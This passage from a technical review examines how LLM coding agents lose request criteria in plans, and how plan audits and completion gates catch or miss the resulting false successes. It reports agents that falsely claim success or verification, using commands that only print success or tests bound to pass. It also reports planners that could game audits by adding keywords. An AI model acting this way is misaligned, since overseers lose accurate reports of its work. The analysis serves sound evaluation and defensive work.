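Sometimes the defect appears when a model repairs a plan. Rosa and colleagues let GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, revise files that had failed the checks. On one group of problems, the revisions raised the acceptance rate from 40.0% to 41.7% but lowered the share that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. GPT-5.5 didn't show this decline on the same problems.

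*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) reports a similar repair in a system that plans work for a modular production line. This system also uses a formal solver to produce the plan, while language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) explain the result and propose changes if no plan exists. In one test, a user wanted to transport and drill a part, but the request named a station that the conveyor couldn't reach. The sensible repair was to change the destination to station 7, at the end of the conveyor. In two of five repetitions, the model instead proposed station 3, where the part already was. Because the part no longer had to move, the solver found a valid plan with no transport step.

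This case shows that the four kinds of defect can cause one another. The model changed a value, which led the solver to drop a step. The system asks the user to approve each repair, but a user who sees only a new station number may not realise that the change removes the transport.

An agent can also put a correct value in the wrong place. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which a user revises or withdraws parts of a request before the agent acts. In the tasks that required a function call, agents commonly put a replacement value into the wrong slot. When booking a flight, for instance, an agent might enter a new return date as the departure date. The call would contain every value the user wanted, so someone who checked only for missing values would not notice the error.

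Zhang and colleagues noticed this error when reading the agents' runs, but they don't report how often it occurred. It can't explain much of the overall decline they measured, because scores on the function-calling tasks didn't fall as the number of revisions grew. Across all tasks, eight recent models completely solved 58% to 64% when they got the final request directly, and 18% to 26% when they had to work it out from a conversation with many revisions. The revisions mattered more than the conversation's length. In one comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a direct request, 0.734 for conversations without revisions, and 0.469 for equally long conversations with revisions.

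In another test, the researchers gave an agent the exact final requirements but left the old conversation in its context. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the score for a direct request. So if a requester changes the criteria halfway through a job, giving the planner the new list in a fresh session is probably safer than adding a correction to the old session.

### How small losses add up

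A planner that rarely loses a criterion can still produce many defective plans, because a single loss is enough to break plan coverage. If each criterion has a 98% chance of reaching the plan intact, and losses are independent, the chance that all n criteria survive is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 87% for seven criteria and 67% for twenty. The 98% is an illustrative assumption, since none of these studies measured such a rate for software plans.

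Independence between losses is also an assumption, and Deng's cases suggest that it is wrong. The plan for the duplicates job lost at least five of its seven items, while other plans were intact. If losses cluster like this, more plans keep every item, but the defective ones lose more. The table shows how much this could matter, and also includes the 93.8% survival rate that Salle and colleagues found for feature requirements in session summaries.

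| Survival rate per criterion | Number of criteria | Plans with no loss, if losses are independent | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7 | 87% | 86% | 98% |
| 98% | 20 | 67% | 60% | 98% |
| 93.8% | 7 | 64% | 57% | 93.8% |
| 93.8% | 20 | 28% | 0% | 93.8% |

The share is lowest if the losses are spread over as many plans as possible, and highest if they all fall in the same few plans. When each of seven criteria survives in 98% of plans, assuming independent losses gives a result close to the worst case, so 87% is a cautious estimate. If losses are independent, each criterion would need a survival rate of about 99.7% for a planner to keep all of twenty criteria in 95% of its plans.

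Each further rewriting, like a longer list, makes it more likely that a criterion will be lost. If a model drafts the criteria, a planner turns them into steps and a main agent summarises the steps for a subagent, every criterion has to survive three stages. If each of seven criteria has a 98% chance of surviving each stage, all seven reach the subagent in about 65% of cases. An executor that can open the original list avoids most of this risk.

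The same arithmetic makes average scores misleading. If a planner preserves 98% of all criteria and each job has twenty, up to 40% of its plans could be defective. *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark of long planning tasks, found that models satisfied most of the individual constraints on a travel plan, but the best model got only 35.0% of the plans completely right, because a single scheduling conflict or budget overrun was enough to make a plan fail. Those errors can arise when the model solves the task as well as when it restates the request, so the 35.0% figure can't be used to estimate how often software plans are defective.

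## Checking the plan against the request before work starts

A plan defect is easiest to fix before the executor has written any code, because the fix is then an edit to a short text. Deng tried two kinds of plan audit. In one, a script searches the plan for words from the request. In the other, a language model checks whether the plan covers everything in the request. Both audits caught the three defective plans behind the false successes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Deng had designed the audits with those plans in mind. The audits also stopped several plans that would probably have led to good work.

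### Searching the plan for words from the request

The script needs no model and takes about a millisecond. It first joins three parts of the plan into one string: the one-line definition of done, the command in each gate, and the description of each step. Then it applies three rules:

1. Every Python file name in the request must occur somewhere in the string.
2. If the request contains "test_", "unittest" or "pytest", the string must contain at least one of them too.
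3. If the request contains certain words about unsafe input, such as "reject" or "raises", the string must contain at least one word from a similar list, which includes "reject", "raises", "ValueError" and "assert".

If a rule fails, the run doesn't start. The table shows the rules applied by hand to two plans. The renamed plan is W1's plan for hello.py; W1 is the weak planner behind all three false successes. In the merged plan, which is for the path job, a single gate, "raises ValueError", replaces five rules about unsafe paths. W1 often changed file names as well, so the example assumes this plan kept the right file name and the test.

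| Rule | Renamed plan | Merged plan |
|---|---|---|
| File names | Fails. The plan has hellopy.py, but neither hello.py nor test_hello.py. | Passes |
| Tests | Fails. The plan mentions no test. | Passes |
| Rejection | Doesn't apply | Passes, because the plan contains "ValueError" |

The script correctly blocks the renamed plan, but it lets the merged plan through because one keyword satisfies the rejection rule, however many kinds of input the request lists. In the main text, Deng describes a stricter script that requires a matching gate for every rejection clause. That version would block the merged plan, but the printed code doesn't include that rule.

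The rejection rule has other weaknesses. The word "assert" satisfies it, and most Python tests contain that word, so a gate that asserts that 2 + 2 is 4 would satisfy the rule. The prefix "safe_" also satisfies it, so a plan for the path job could pass just by naming the function to be written, safe_join. The rule as printed matches "reject" only as a whole word, so a request that used only "rejects" wouldn't trigger it.

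Even the file name rule, the strongest of the three, can pass a plan for the wrong file, because the script accepts a name that occurs inside a longer one. For example, "test_hello.py" contains "hello.py". If W1 had changed the program's name to hellopy.py but kept the test in test_hello.py, the script would have found both names from the request and a mention of a test, and passed the plan. The script caught the wrong name in the real plan only because W1 had also dropped the test.

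The other gap is that the script also searches the step descriptions for each name, although according to a comment in the script, the name must appear in a gate or in the definition of done. A plan could therefore describe a step as "create hello.py", use a gate that looks for hellopy.py, and still pass. Plan coverage depends only on the gates, so a name in a description shouldn't count.

Both gaps are easy to close. The script could use the whole-word option in grep, the standard search program it already runs, and search only the gate commands. It should also look for function names and for files in languages other than Python, both of which it currently ignores. For example, a plan that kept urldedup.py but renamed dedup to deduplicate would pass.

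A stricter search would still show only that a gate contains a file name. A command that prints "hello.py" contains the right name and always succeeds. The search can also block a sound plan. A gate that runs every test in the folder covers test_hello.py without naming it, so the script would stop the run.

### Asking a model to compare the two texts

For the other audit, Deng gives a language model the request and the plan and asks whether the plan refers to every concrete requirement. The model may accept different wording that amounts to the same check. It has no tools and can't run code or open files, so it judges only whether the plan contains the right things. It must reply with one line, either "PASS" or "FAIL" with a one-sentence reason. The software treats an empty or malformed reply as a failure, so a garbled answer can delay a job but can't approve a plan. Each call takes about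 three seconds.

The model judge finds defects that a word search can't. For W1's plan to remove duplicate web addresses, the script reported only that urldedup.py was missing. The judge found the wrong function name and the missing checks for letter case, trailing slashes, fragments and order.

The judge gave a less complete reason for blocking the hello.py plan. It mentioned the missing test but not the wrong file name, although the prompt gives the change from hello.py to hellopy.py as an example of a failure. A planner that fixed only the missing test would add test_hello.py and leave hellopy.py in place. The script would then pass the revised plan, because the new test's name contains "hello.py". The judge therefore needs to reread the whole plan after every revision.

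The prompt shares a weakness with the script. It lets the judge accept a requirement that appears anywhere in the plan, even in a description. Deng is also unclear about which model did the judging, first naming the model labelled "frontier small" and later a smaller open model that stayed the same for every planner. The frontier small model was also one of the planners, so if it was the judge, it checked its own plans and may have repeated its own misreadings.

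### What the audits did to W1's runs

Deng ran the seven small Python jobs again with W1 as the planner, once with each audit.

| Audit | Plans blocked | Correct and reported as done | Stopped without claiming success | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Script | 6 of 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Model judge | 7 of 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

With either audit in place, no run falsely reported success, but no run finished the work either. The script let through only one plan, for the shared counter, and that run reached its 15-minute limit before it finished. A rule that blocked every plan without reading it would have produced the same outcomes as the judge. These results therefore don't show whether either audit can distinguish good plans from bad ones.

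Most of the blocks were still correct. W1 wrote new plans for these runs, and in the run with the script it changed the file name in six of the seven plans. Deng counts W1's two earlier successes, the counter and FizzBuzz, as losses caused by the audit. That seems to blame the script too much, because it allowed the new counter plan and rightly blocked the new FizzBuzz plan, which had the wrong file name.

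Someone who saw six of seven plans blocked would probably choose another planner. They could also skip the planning step, because W1 got six of the seven jobs right when it worked directly from the request. For this model, a plan followed by an audit did worse than no plan, though seven jobs are too few to be conclusive.

Deng's summary figure of three successes lost with the judge across the three weaker models is unreliable. Without an audit, the per-model counts add up to the full 21 runs: 6 correct results reported as done, 5 correct results without a claim, 7 stalls and 3 false successes. But the summary table, which compares runs with and without the judge, accounts for only 18 runs without it and 19 with it. The text also attributes one lost success to M2, a model that had no completed successes to lose.

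### Audits built from the failures they caught

Deng reports that a 60-line script eliminated the only kind of real false success in the development corpus, and calls this the paper's strongest empirical claim. The script did block the three plans with this failure, but Deng wrote its rules after studying those plans and tested them on the same ones. The result shows that the script works as intended on known cases, but gives little idea of how it would do on new ones.

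The judge had similar help. Besides the changed name, its prompt gives the missing test_hello.py as an example of a failure. Its examples of acceptable plans include a file called counter.py and a thread-safety check with 32 simultaneous threads, and one of the seven jobs, the counter job, tests thread safety. When the judge later blocked W1's counter plan for having no thread-safety gate, it was following an example in its prompt.

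The new runs don't remove this problem, because W1 wrote the new plans for the same jobs and with the same tendency to mangle file names. Deng also ran both audits on the plans that a strong model had written for the three jobs, and both audits passed all of them. The basic validation therefore covered six plans, three bad and three good.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, is more cautious about a similar test. Madatha built software that enforces rules on coding agents and gave it 45 deliberate violations, such as altered files and forbidden commands. The software caught all 45, but Madatha says this only confirms that "hand-written detectors match inputs constructed to be detected". The same caution applies to Deng's script.

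A more convincing test would use new jobs and several planners. Someone who hadn't written the audit would decide which plans were defective, and the results would include the defects the audit missed and the good plans it blocked.

### Plans blocked although the work might have passed

The best available evidence on how the audits treat good plans comes from a pilot of 35 runs, with five planners each attempting the seven jobs. Deng used both audits, and the judge read only the plans that the script had passed. Together the audits blocked 14 plans, including all seven from W1 and seven from the four stronger planners. Deng counts blocking the stronger planners' seven plans as mistakes, because the executor would have produced work from them that passed the oracle.

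The seven runs never took place, so this is an inference. It is a good one for the frontier small model, which had completed all seven jobs correctly without an audit and completed four in the pilot, where the audit blocked the other three. It is also reasonable for the strongest model, which had one plan blocked and had completed every job before. It is slightly weaker for M1, which had two plans blocked and had produced correct code for six of the seven jobs. M2 had one plan blocked, but it had produced correct code for only three jobs, so its run could easily have failed anyway.

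Whether these blocks were wrong depends on the purpose of the audit. Five of them stopped path and duplicates plans that were missing clauses. The judge correctly found that these plans lacked plan coverage. The five blocks were wrong only as predictions of failure, because a capable executor that can read the original request may satisfy a clause that no gate checks.

Such a block is useful to someone who wants a guarantee, since the plan offered no protection if the executor forgot a clause, but it is a nuisance to someone who wants the finished program. The audit blocked seven of the 28 runs by the four stronger planners, or 25%. Deng accepts these blocks because people can see a stalled job but not a false success. In Deng's later, larger evaluation, the audit stopped a much higher share of runs, 866 of 1,050, before any work began.

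### Linking each criterion to a check

Both of Deng's audits treat the plan as a single block of text. An alternative is to number the acceptance criteria and record which check covers each one. Madatha's system keeps such a record for finished code. The record lists each criterion's current status, the files that implement it and the tests that verify it. The system also stores a digital fingerprint of the approved specification, so any later change to the criteria is easy to detect.

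In Madatha's one worked example, an agent built a task-management service with 26 acceptance criteria. In the final phase, the system found that criterion AC-018 had code but no registered test, and it blocked the agent's work from being merged into the main codebase. A later audit added the missing test link. A search for the word "test" would have missed this gap because the project had tests for other criteria.

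The record depends on the agent, which must register each link by running a command. An agent could write a good test and forget to register it, or register a test that has nothing to do with the criterion. As Madatha acknowledges, the system can detect missing links but can't make the agent record them faithfully. The check also runs after the implementation, so it can stop a merge but can't prevent the wasted work.

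Chen and Cheng (2026), in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, describe stricter checks in a system they built to manage software projects. Each specification includes scenarios, which set out a situation, an action and the expected result. Ordinary programs check that every scenario has a test, except those the specification explicitly defers, and that no test refers to a nonexistent scenario. Each test must also check the right kind of outcome and mention the values quoted in its scenario. If a FizzBuzz scenario specified the range 1–15, a test that mentioned only 1–100 would fail.

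These checks also run on finished code and tests, but the same idea would work for a plan. Let c₁ to cₙ be the acceptance criteria and G the request, as before. The plan has coverage if three things are true:

- The criteria together capture the request: c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ⇒ G.
- Every criterion has at least one gate linked to it.
- For every criterion, the linked gates are enough to establish it.

If every gate holds, then every criterion holds, and so does G. A program can easily check that each criterion has a link, but it can't generally check whether the link is valid. In the merged path plan, a planner could link the "raises ValueError" gate to all five rejection rules, and the plan would still be defective even though every rule had a gate.

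The links do make the remaining question easier for a human or model to answer. A reviewer can take one criterion at a time and ask whether work that breaks it could still pass the linked gate, instead of asking whether the whole plan covers the request. For example, if the gate tries only "..", work that mishandles absolute paths could still pass, so the plan needs another test case. This kind of review should help more with longer requests, though neither Madatha nor Chen and Cheng measured how many defects it catches.

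Chen and Cheng also keep good and bad examples for every check and verify that the check still flags the bad ones. They separately confirm that it reaches the files it should scan, because a check that scans no files also reports no faults. A team could do the same for a plan audit by collecting old defective plans and rerunning the audit on them whenever it changes the script, the prompt or the judging model. The team should keep those plans out of the judging model's prompt.

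Linking doesn't help if the criteria are wrong. Chen and Cheng use the term "false-green condition" for when work passes every check against a specification that doesn't match what people need. This is another reason to compare the list of criteria with the requester's original words.

### Planted errors and real ones

Testing a judge by inserting errors into good plans and counting how many it finds can be misleading, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) shows in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*. The method is tempting because there are few real plan defects to test on. The study concerns a personal repository of documents and scripts, including rule files for coding agents. Every month, a language model audits the documentation for statements that no longer match the files, a problem known as drift.

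Hassanzadeh Aliabadi copied the repository as it stood just before a large clean-up that corrected 47 outdated statements, then planted 20 more errors in the copy. Three Anthropic models each audited the copy three times.

| Model | Average share of real drift found | Average share of planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |

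Every model did far better on the planted errors than on the real drift. The true gap may be wider, because an earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47 real items. The list therefore favours drift that models can detect. Opus delegated its reading to smaller Haiku agents, which might explain why it found less real drift than Sonnet.

How often the models found an error depended heavily on the kind of error. Over the nine audits, they found renamed identifiers in 25 of 27 chances and wrong item counts in 26 of 36, but incorrect descriptions of what a script does in only 6 of 18. If plan audits follow the same pattern, a judge will usually notice that hello.py has become hellopy.py, but will more often miss a gate that describes the wrong behaviour. A test set full of changed names would then overstate the judge's accuracy.

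Repeating the audit helped less than independent audits would have. Three Sonnet audits together found 63.8% of the real items. If each audit had an independent 49.6% chance of finding each item, the three would have found 1 − 0.504³, or about 87%. All nine audits, across the three models, missed the same 12 items, so some errors are evidently hard for all these models to find.

At least 93% of the findings in every audit were correct. The nine audits produced only eight false alarms in total, but that is still almost one per audit. A person reading a list of findings can easily dismiss a false alarm, but if the audit stops the job at the first finding, each false alarm blocks a plan.

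The percentages don't apply to plans. The models had to search a whole repository, and some errors were visible only in its history, whereas a plan judge reads only two short texts. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also studied only one repository, the author's own. The difference between real and planted errors is still a good reason to distrust a high score on planted ones.

### A thousand plans

Suppose 130 of 1,000 plans are defective, the rate from the earlier example, in which each of seven criteria has a 98% chance of reaching the plan. Suppose also that the audit blocks 20% of the good plans, slightly below the rate for the stronger planners in Deng's pilot, and catches either 50% or 80% of the defective ones (its recall), close to Sonnet's results on real and planted errors. For simplicity, assume that every defective plan leads to a false success and every good plan to good work.

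| | No audit | 50% recall | 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective plans that run | 130 | 65 | 26 |
| Good plans that run | 870 | 696 | 696 |
| Good plans blocked | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| Defective share of the plans that run | 13.0% | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Good share of the blocked plans | – | 73% | 63% |

Even at 80% recall, the audit misses 26 defective plans and blocks 174 good ones to stop 104 bad ones, or 1.7 good plans for each bad one. At 50% recall, the ratio is 2.7. If nobody follows up on blocked plans, the audit is worth having only if a false success does more than 1.7 times the harm of a lost job at 80% recall, or 2.7 times at 50%. That is probably true for code that goes straight to customers, but less likely for a prototype that someone will try out the same afternoon.

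The audit becomes less worthwhile as the planner improves, unless its false-block rate also falls. If only 20 of the 1,000 plans were defective, an audit with 80% recall and a 20% false-block rate would stop 16 defective plans and block 196 good ones, about 12 for each defective plan it stopped.

Running the judge several times and blocking a plan after any objection would block even more good plans. If the gain matched Sonnet's, three audits would raise recall from 50% to about 64% and stop 83 defective plans instead of 65. If their false alarms were independent, they would also block about 425 good plans instead of 174. The false alarms would probably overlap somewhat, as the missed errors did, so the real number would be lower, but using the extra calls to recheck each objection still seems better.

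In these figures, as in Deng's experiments, a block ends the job. But a blocked plan can instead go to a person or back to the planner. If a person spent five minutes on each, the 278 blocked plans at 80% recall would take about 23 hours, or 13 minutes for every defect caught. Writing a new plan takes much less time. If the planner wrote one new plan for each blocked job, with the same error rates and independent results, about 890 jobs would run on good plans, compared with 870 without an audit. The number of defective plans that ran would rise from 26 to about 33.

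The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful here too. In Deng's pilot, most of the blocks on stronger planners came from two jobs with long lists of conditions, so a new plan for one of those jobs might well fail for the same reason. This is a reason to limit automatic attempts. Madatha's system allows three rounds of repairs by default before it asks a person, and Chen and Cheng's stops when the number of violations hasn't fallen for three rounds in a row.

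A planner that is told why its plan was blocked can also satisfy the audit without improving the plan. If the script requires a mention of rejection, the planner can simply add the word "reject" to a step description. The opposite problem is a false alarm, in which the audit blocks a sound plan. Chen and Cheng's rule for false alarms is to correct the check and never change the work just to satisfy it. For a plan audit, someone should therefore review a disputed block before the planner adds the missing keyword to a sound plan.

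## Running the plan with completion gates

A plan audit happens once, before work starts. During the work, Deng's system, Autopilot, relies on the plan's gates and may report "done" only after every gate has run and passed. Deng proves that this rule prevents false reports of success if three assumptions hold. The proof is short, but making the assumptions true is hard.

Autopilot runs in fresh sessions called ticks. Each tick does one piece of work and runs the gate for the current step. If the gate passes, the next tick starts on the next step. If it fails, the agent tries a known fix or some other reversible action, and after a set number of attempts it records that the step failed.

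Each tick loads only the saved state, so the number of tokens it reads doesn't depend on how long the job has been running. If the state takes c tokens and the job takes T ticks, the agent reads about cT tokens of state. An agent that rereads its whole history at every step reads an amount that grows with T². With 2,000 new tokens per step, that agent would read about 10 million tokens over 100 steps, compared with 200,000 for one that loads a saved state of 2,000 tokens. The 200,000 estimate is a little low for Autopilot, because its saved state includes a history of the run and stays small only if something trims it.

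### The theorem and its proof

Let G be the request, as before. For each step s, let gₛ be the condition that the step's gate is meant to establish, and let checkₛ be the command that tests it. The theorem assumes:

- **Gate soundness:** if checkₛ passes, gₛ is true.
- **Floor enforcement:** the system can reach "done" only if every check on the way has actually run and passed.
- **Plan coverage:** g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⇒ G.

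The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a run has ended with "done".
2. By floor enforcement, every check ran and passed.
3. By gate soundness, all the conditions g₁ to gₙ are true.
4. By plan coverage, G is true, so the work meets the request.

Renaming the file breaks only plan coverage. The argument holds through step 3 but fails at step 4, because a working hellopy.py doesn't imply that hello.py exists.

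Step 3 also depends on each condition staying true after its gate has passed, an assumption missing from the theorem. Suppose an early gate confirms that safe_join rejects absolute paths, and a later step rewrites the function to handle symbolic links and breaks that rule. If the later step's gate also passes, the run can end with "done" even though the first condition is now false. As Deng describes the system, each step runs its own gate, and nothing requires the earlier gates to run again. A last step that reruns every gate on the finished files would catch this, but most checks would run twice.

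Gate soundness is also harder to secure than Deng suggests. The paper treats it as a property of Autopilot's own code, which unit tests can confirm. Those tests can show that the system runs each command and records the result correctly, but a language model writes new commands for every job, and the tests can't show that a command establishes the condition it is meant to check. For example, a gate for thread safety might start 32 threads and check the total, and a faulty counter could pass by luck and reach the user. That is a failure of soundness if the gate's condition is "the counter is thread-safe", but if the condition is only "this run gave the right total", the gate is sound and the failure is in plan coverage.

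### Why an over-strict gate causes a stall

A gate can fail even when the work is correct, for instance if it compares the output with an expected text and the output has an extra blank line. The agent then retries until it reaches the limit, and the run stops without reaching "done". The proof uses only the fact that a passed check means the condition is true. It doesn't assume that a failed check means the condition is false, so a check that fails too often can't cause a false success. A gate stricter than the request can't cause one either, since work that passes it also meets the request.

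This protection covers only gates that err in one direction. The gate for hellopy.py errs in both directions, because it rejects the file the person asked for and accepts one they didn't.

Running out of time, like an over-strict gate, can keep Autopilot from reporting success on correct work. In a pilot with four small jobs and Deng's strongest model, Autopilot reported success on two. It also wrote correct code for the other two, FizzBuzz and a CSV reader, but the 15-minute limit expired before the last gate had run. ReAct, which has no gates, finished all four jobs correctly with the same model. Autopilot's plan for FizzBuzz, a program of about a dozen lines, had five steps.

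The drawback was larger for M2, a slower mid-tier model. Over seven jobs without an audit, M2 never reached "done" under Autopilot, although its code was correct in three of them. Under ReAct, it reported four correct results. Neither system had a false success with M2, so the gates delayed these jobs without preventing any.

### The evaluation with 3,150 runs

Deng's main evaluation compares Autopilot with two other systems. In Reflexion, an agent comments on its failed attempts, tries again, and finally declares the task complete or incomplete. StateFlow, like Autopilot, moves an agent through a fixed set of states, but the agent can reach the final state without passing any executable gates.

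The 70 tasks are 20 small "trap" jobs, in which the obvious solution is wrong, and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each system attempted every task with three models (the frontier small model, M1 and M2) and five random seeds, for a total of 1,050 runs per system. Each run had a ten-minute limit. The figures for Reflexion and StateFlow come from a second round of runs because Deng found that a software error had invalidated the first.

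| System | Correct and reported as done | False success | Stalled | Underclaim | False-success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 928 | 32 | 0.95% (0.38–1.62) |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 674 | 199 | 8.10% (6.48–9.81) |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 488 | 6 | 25.05% (22.48–27.62) |

The paper lists 85 correct results for Autopilot, but that makes the row add up to 1,055, five more than the number of runs. The percentages in the text (26.67% of the 300 trap runs and none of the 750 SWE-bench Lite runs) give 80 correct results, which brings the total to 1,050.

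Almost all of the difference in false-success rates between the systems comes from SWE-bench Lite, where the rates were 0.67% for Autopilot, 10.27% for Reflexion and 33.73% for StateFlow. On the trap jobs, the rates were 1.67%, 2.67% and 3.33%, respectively, and the interval for the difference between Autopilot and StateFlow includes zero.

The intervals are probably too narrow. Deng calculated them by resampling individual runs, which treats the five seeds of one task as independent. But the models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so repeats of the same task may have been much alike. For M1 and M2, which had no false successes under Autopilot, the paper prints an interval from 0.00% to 0.00%, because resampling only zeros always gives zero. Even with 350 independent runs per model, a true rate of up to about 0.9% would be compatible with seeing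 no false successes.

### The same results with other denominators

A rate per run favours a system that rarely finishes anything. Users need to know how often a "done" report is false and how much of their work gets done. The figures below are calculated from the counts above; Deng does not report them.

| Measure | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" claims that were false | 11.1% (10 of 90) | 48.0% (85 of 177) | 47.3% (263 of 556) |
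| Runs with correct work, claimed or not | 10.7% (112) | 27.7% (291) | 28.5% (299) |
| Correct work reported as done | 71% | 32% | 98% |
| Runs without correct work that ended in "done" | 1.1% | 11.2% | 35.0% |

Autopilot's claims were still much more reliable than the others', but one in nine was false, so false claims were far from impossible. Autopilot did worse on SWE-bench Lite, where it reported "done" five times, each time falsely, and solved no task.

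Reflexion and StateFlow produced nearly the same amount of correct work, but Reflexion did not report success for two-thirds of its correct results. StateFlow reported success for nearly all of its correct results and also for about a third of its failures.

Which system is better depends on how much harm a false success does. Suppose a correct result reported as done scores 1, a false success scores −h, and every other outcome scores 0. Autopilot then scores 80 − 10h and StateFlow 293 − 263h, so Autopilot is better once h exceeds about 0.84. It beats Reflexion once h exceeds 0.16. But if h exceeds 8, running nothing is better than running Autopilot. On SWE-bench Lite alone, running nothing is better at any positive h.

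### Whether the gates made the difference

Deng argues that comparing Autopilot with StateFlow isolates the effect of the gates, because StateFlow has the same kind of state machine and the same time limit but doesn't enforce gates. However, StateFlow also lacked the audit that Autopilot's plans had to pass.

The audit refused 866 of Autopilot's 1,050 runs before any work began, which accounts for 93.3% of its stalls. The gates never ran in those cases, so they can't have affected the results. Work began in only 184 runs. Of these, 80 ended in a correct "done", 32 in an underclaim, 62 in a stall (43 timeouts and 19 with various technical causes) and 10 (5.4%) in a false success.

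The published counts also give a minimum for the audit's share of the difference in false successes. Autopilot stalled in 183 trap runs, so at most 183 of the audit's 866 refusals were in trap runs. At least 683 were therefore among the 750 runs on SWE-bench Lite, which leaves at most 67 in which the agent did any work. StateFlow had 253 false successes on SWE-bench Lite, so at least 253 − 67 = 186 of them were on inputs where the audit stopped Autopilot before any gate ran. The two systems' totals differ by 263 − 10 = 253 false successes, and at least 73% of that difference comes from these inputs.

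The gates might have caught many of those failures given the opportunity, but this experiment doesn't show whether they would have. The only comparison without an audit is in the development corpus, where all three false successes occurred with gates and none with ReAct. W1 wrote all three plans, so this is weak evidence that gates do harm, and it doesn't show that they help.

A better test would compare the system with both gates and an audit, with each alone, and with neither. Deng has released the outcome of every run, so a partial answer may already be available. Counting StateFlow's false successes on the 184 inputs that passed the audit would remove most of the audit's influence from the comparison.

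The high refusal rate also undermines Deng's conclusion that Autopilot can't solve SWE-bench Lite tasks with these models in ten minutes, because Autopilot attempted so few of them. StateFlow solved some under the same limits. Ten of its trap runs were false successes, which leaves at most 290 that could be correct, so at least three of its 293 correct results came from SWE-bench Lite.

Deng doesn't explain the refusals. One possible reason is the audit's rule that every Python file named in the request must appear in the plan. Bug reports often quote error messages that list a dozen files, and a good plan might mention only one of them.

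### The ten false successes that remained

According to Deng, the remaining 0.95% is exactly the rate at which plan coverage failed. That may be true, but the paper doesn't describe the ten cases beyond saying that they all came from the frontier small model. Judging by the percentages, five were trap runs and five were on SWE-bench Lite.

With five seeds per task, that split could come from two tasks that failed every time or ten tasks that failed once each. The cause could be a defective plan that passed the audit, a command that didn't establish its condition, or a later step that undid an earlier one. Someone would need the ten plans, the gate results and the finished files to find out.

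Deng suggests that the two weaker models had no false successes because they couldn't write code plausible enough to get past the audit. But the audit checks the plan before any code exists. It may instead have refused more of the weaker models' plans. The paper doesn't break down the refusals by model.

There may also be more than ten cases. According to an appendix on the 928 stalls, three runs had a saved state of "done" but failed the oracle's check. Deng calls them edge cases and counts them as stalls, but a run that ends in "done" without meeting the request is a false success by the paper's own definition. Including them would raise the rate to 1.2% of runs and 14% of "done" claims. Another 12 runs had state files that the analysis software couldn't read.

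### When the planner writes the checks

Autopilot's gates come from the planner, and other systems have taken this idea further. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, whose planner divides a task into subtasks and writes checks for each one. Some checks are short Python programs that test a result's type, format or value. Others are English instructions that a second model applies to results such as summaries.

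A subtask counts as finished only if all its checks pass. If a check fails, the executor receives the error message or an explanation and tries again, up to three times by default. If the retries also fail, the planner receives a record of what happened and writes a new plan, for up to five rounds.

The checks improved results. With GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the executor, VeriMAP solved 40.54% of the tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. A similar system, whose verifier received only the subtask's instruction, solved 28.38%. GPT-4.1 working alone as a ReAct agent solved 36.49%. Much of VeriMAP's gain came from replanning after failed checks, without which it solved 31.08%. Replanning made no difference on these tasks for the system with the generic verifier. The extra cost was around a tenth of a cent per task.

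The advantage over a single agent wasn't consistent across models. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 89.04% of HumanEval, an easier programming set, while o3 alone solved 95.45%. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model can solve a task easily, writing a good plan for it may be harder than solving it.

Checks like these are good at catching an executor that departs from its instructions. They are much less useful for catching a mistake in the instructions, because the same planner writes the instructions and the checks, and will probably repeat a wrong name in the check. The check then passes, and nothing triggers a retry or a new plan.

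VeriMAP's executor can't correct the mistake either, because Xu and colleagues deliberately don't show it the original task. This keeps each subtask simple enough for a small model, but it removes the last chance to detect the wrong name. Autopilot's executor can at least read the request.

The check is more useful if the planner makes the mistake in only the instruction or only the check. Suppose the instruction names hello.py and the check looks for hellopy.py. Correct work then fails the check, and after a few attempts the planner has to look at the plan again. That wastes time, but it exposes the contradiction. A team could make such contradictions more likely to appear by having a separate model session write the checks from the request, without seeing the plan. Ding and Stevens did something similar when they had one session write the code and another write the tests.

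### Moving on because the agent reports success

Without enforced gates, a system needs another signal that a step is finished, and the easiest one to use is the agent's own report. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) explains why this is risky. The paper's system, PMCoder, keeps a plan with four phases (exploration, hypothesis, implementation and verification) and an episodic memory of what the agent has read, tried and observed during the job. The current phase determines what the system retrieves from memory. If the agent wrongly reports that a fix works, the plan advances, and the false claim affects what the agent sees and does next.

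To see how this happens, Zhang and colleagues examined the first nine runs they came across in which the agent's final message claimed it had verified the fix when it hadn't really checked the issue. Some agents ran commands that only printed a success message. Others wrote tests that were bound to pass because they checked what the new code did instead of what the issue required. The researchers selected only runs with these false claims, so the sample doesn't show how common such claims are.

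A command's exit code, the number that shows whether it ran without error, is poor evidence that a task is complete. A command that only lists a folder or prints a line of text also returns a successful code. A completion gate that runs a command therefore helps only if that command can fail when the work is wrong.

Before the run, PMCoder has a language model write a script to reproduce the reported bug, using only the issue text. The system keeps the script only if it shows the bug in the unmodified code. After an edit, PMCoder runs the script again, up to four times per job. The final verification step can't count as complete in the plan while the bug still appears, but the agent may submit its patch anyway.

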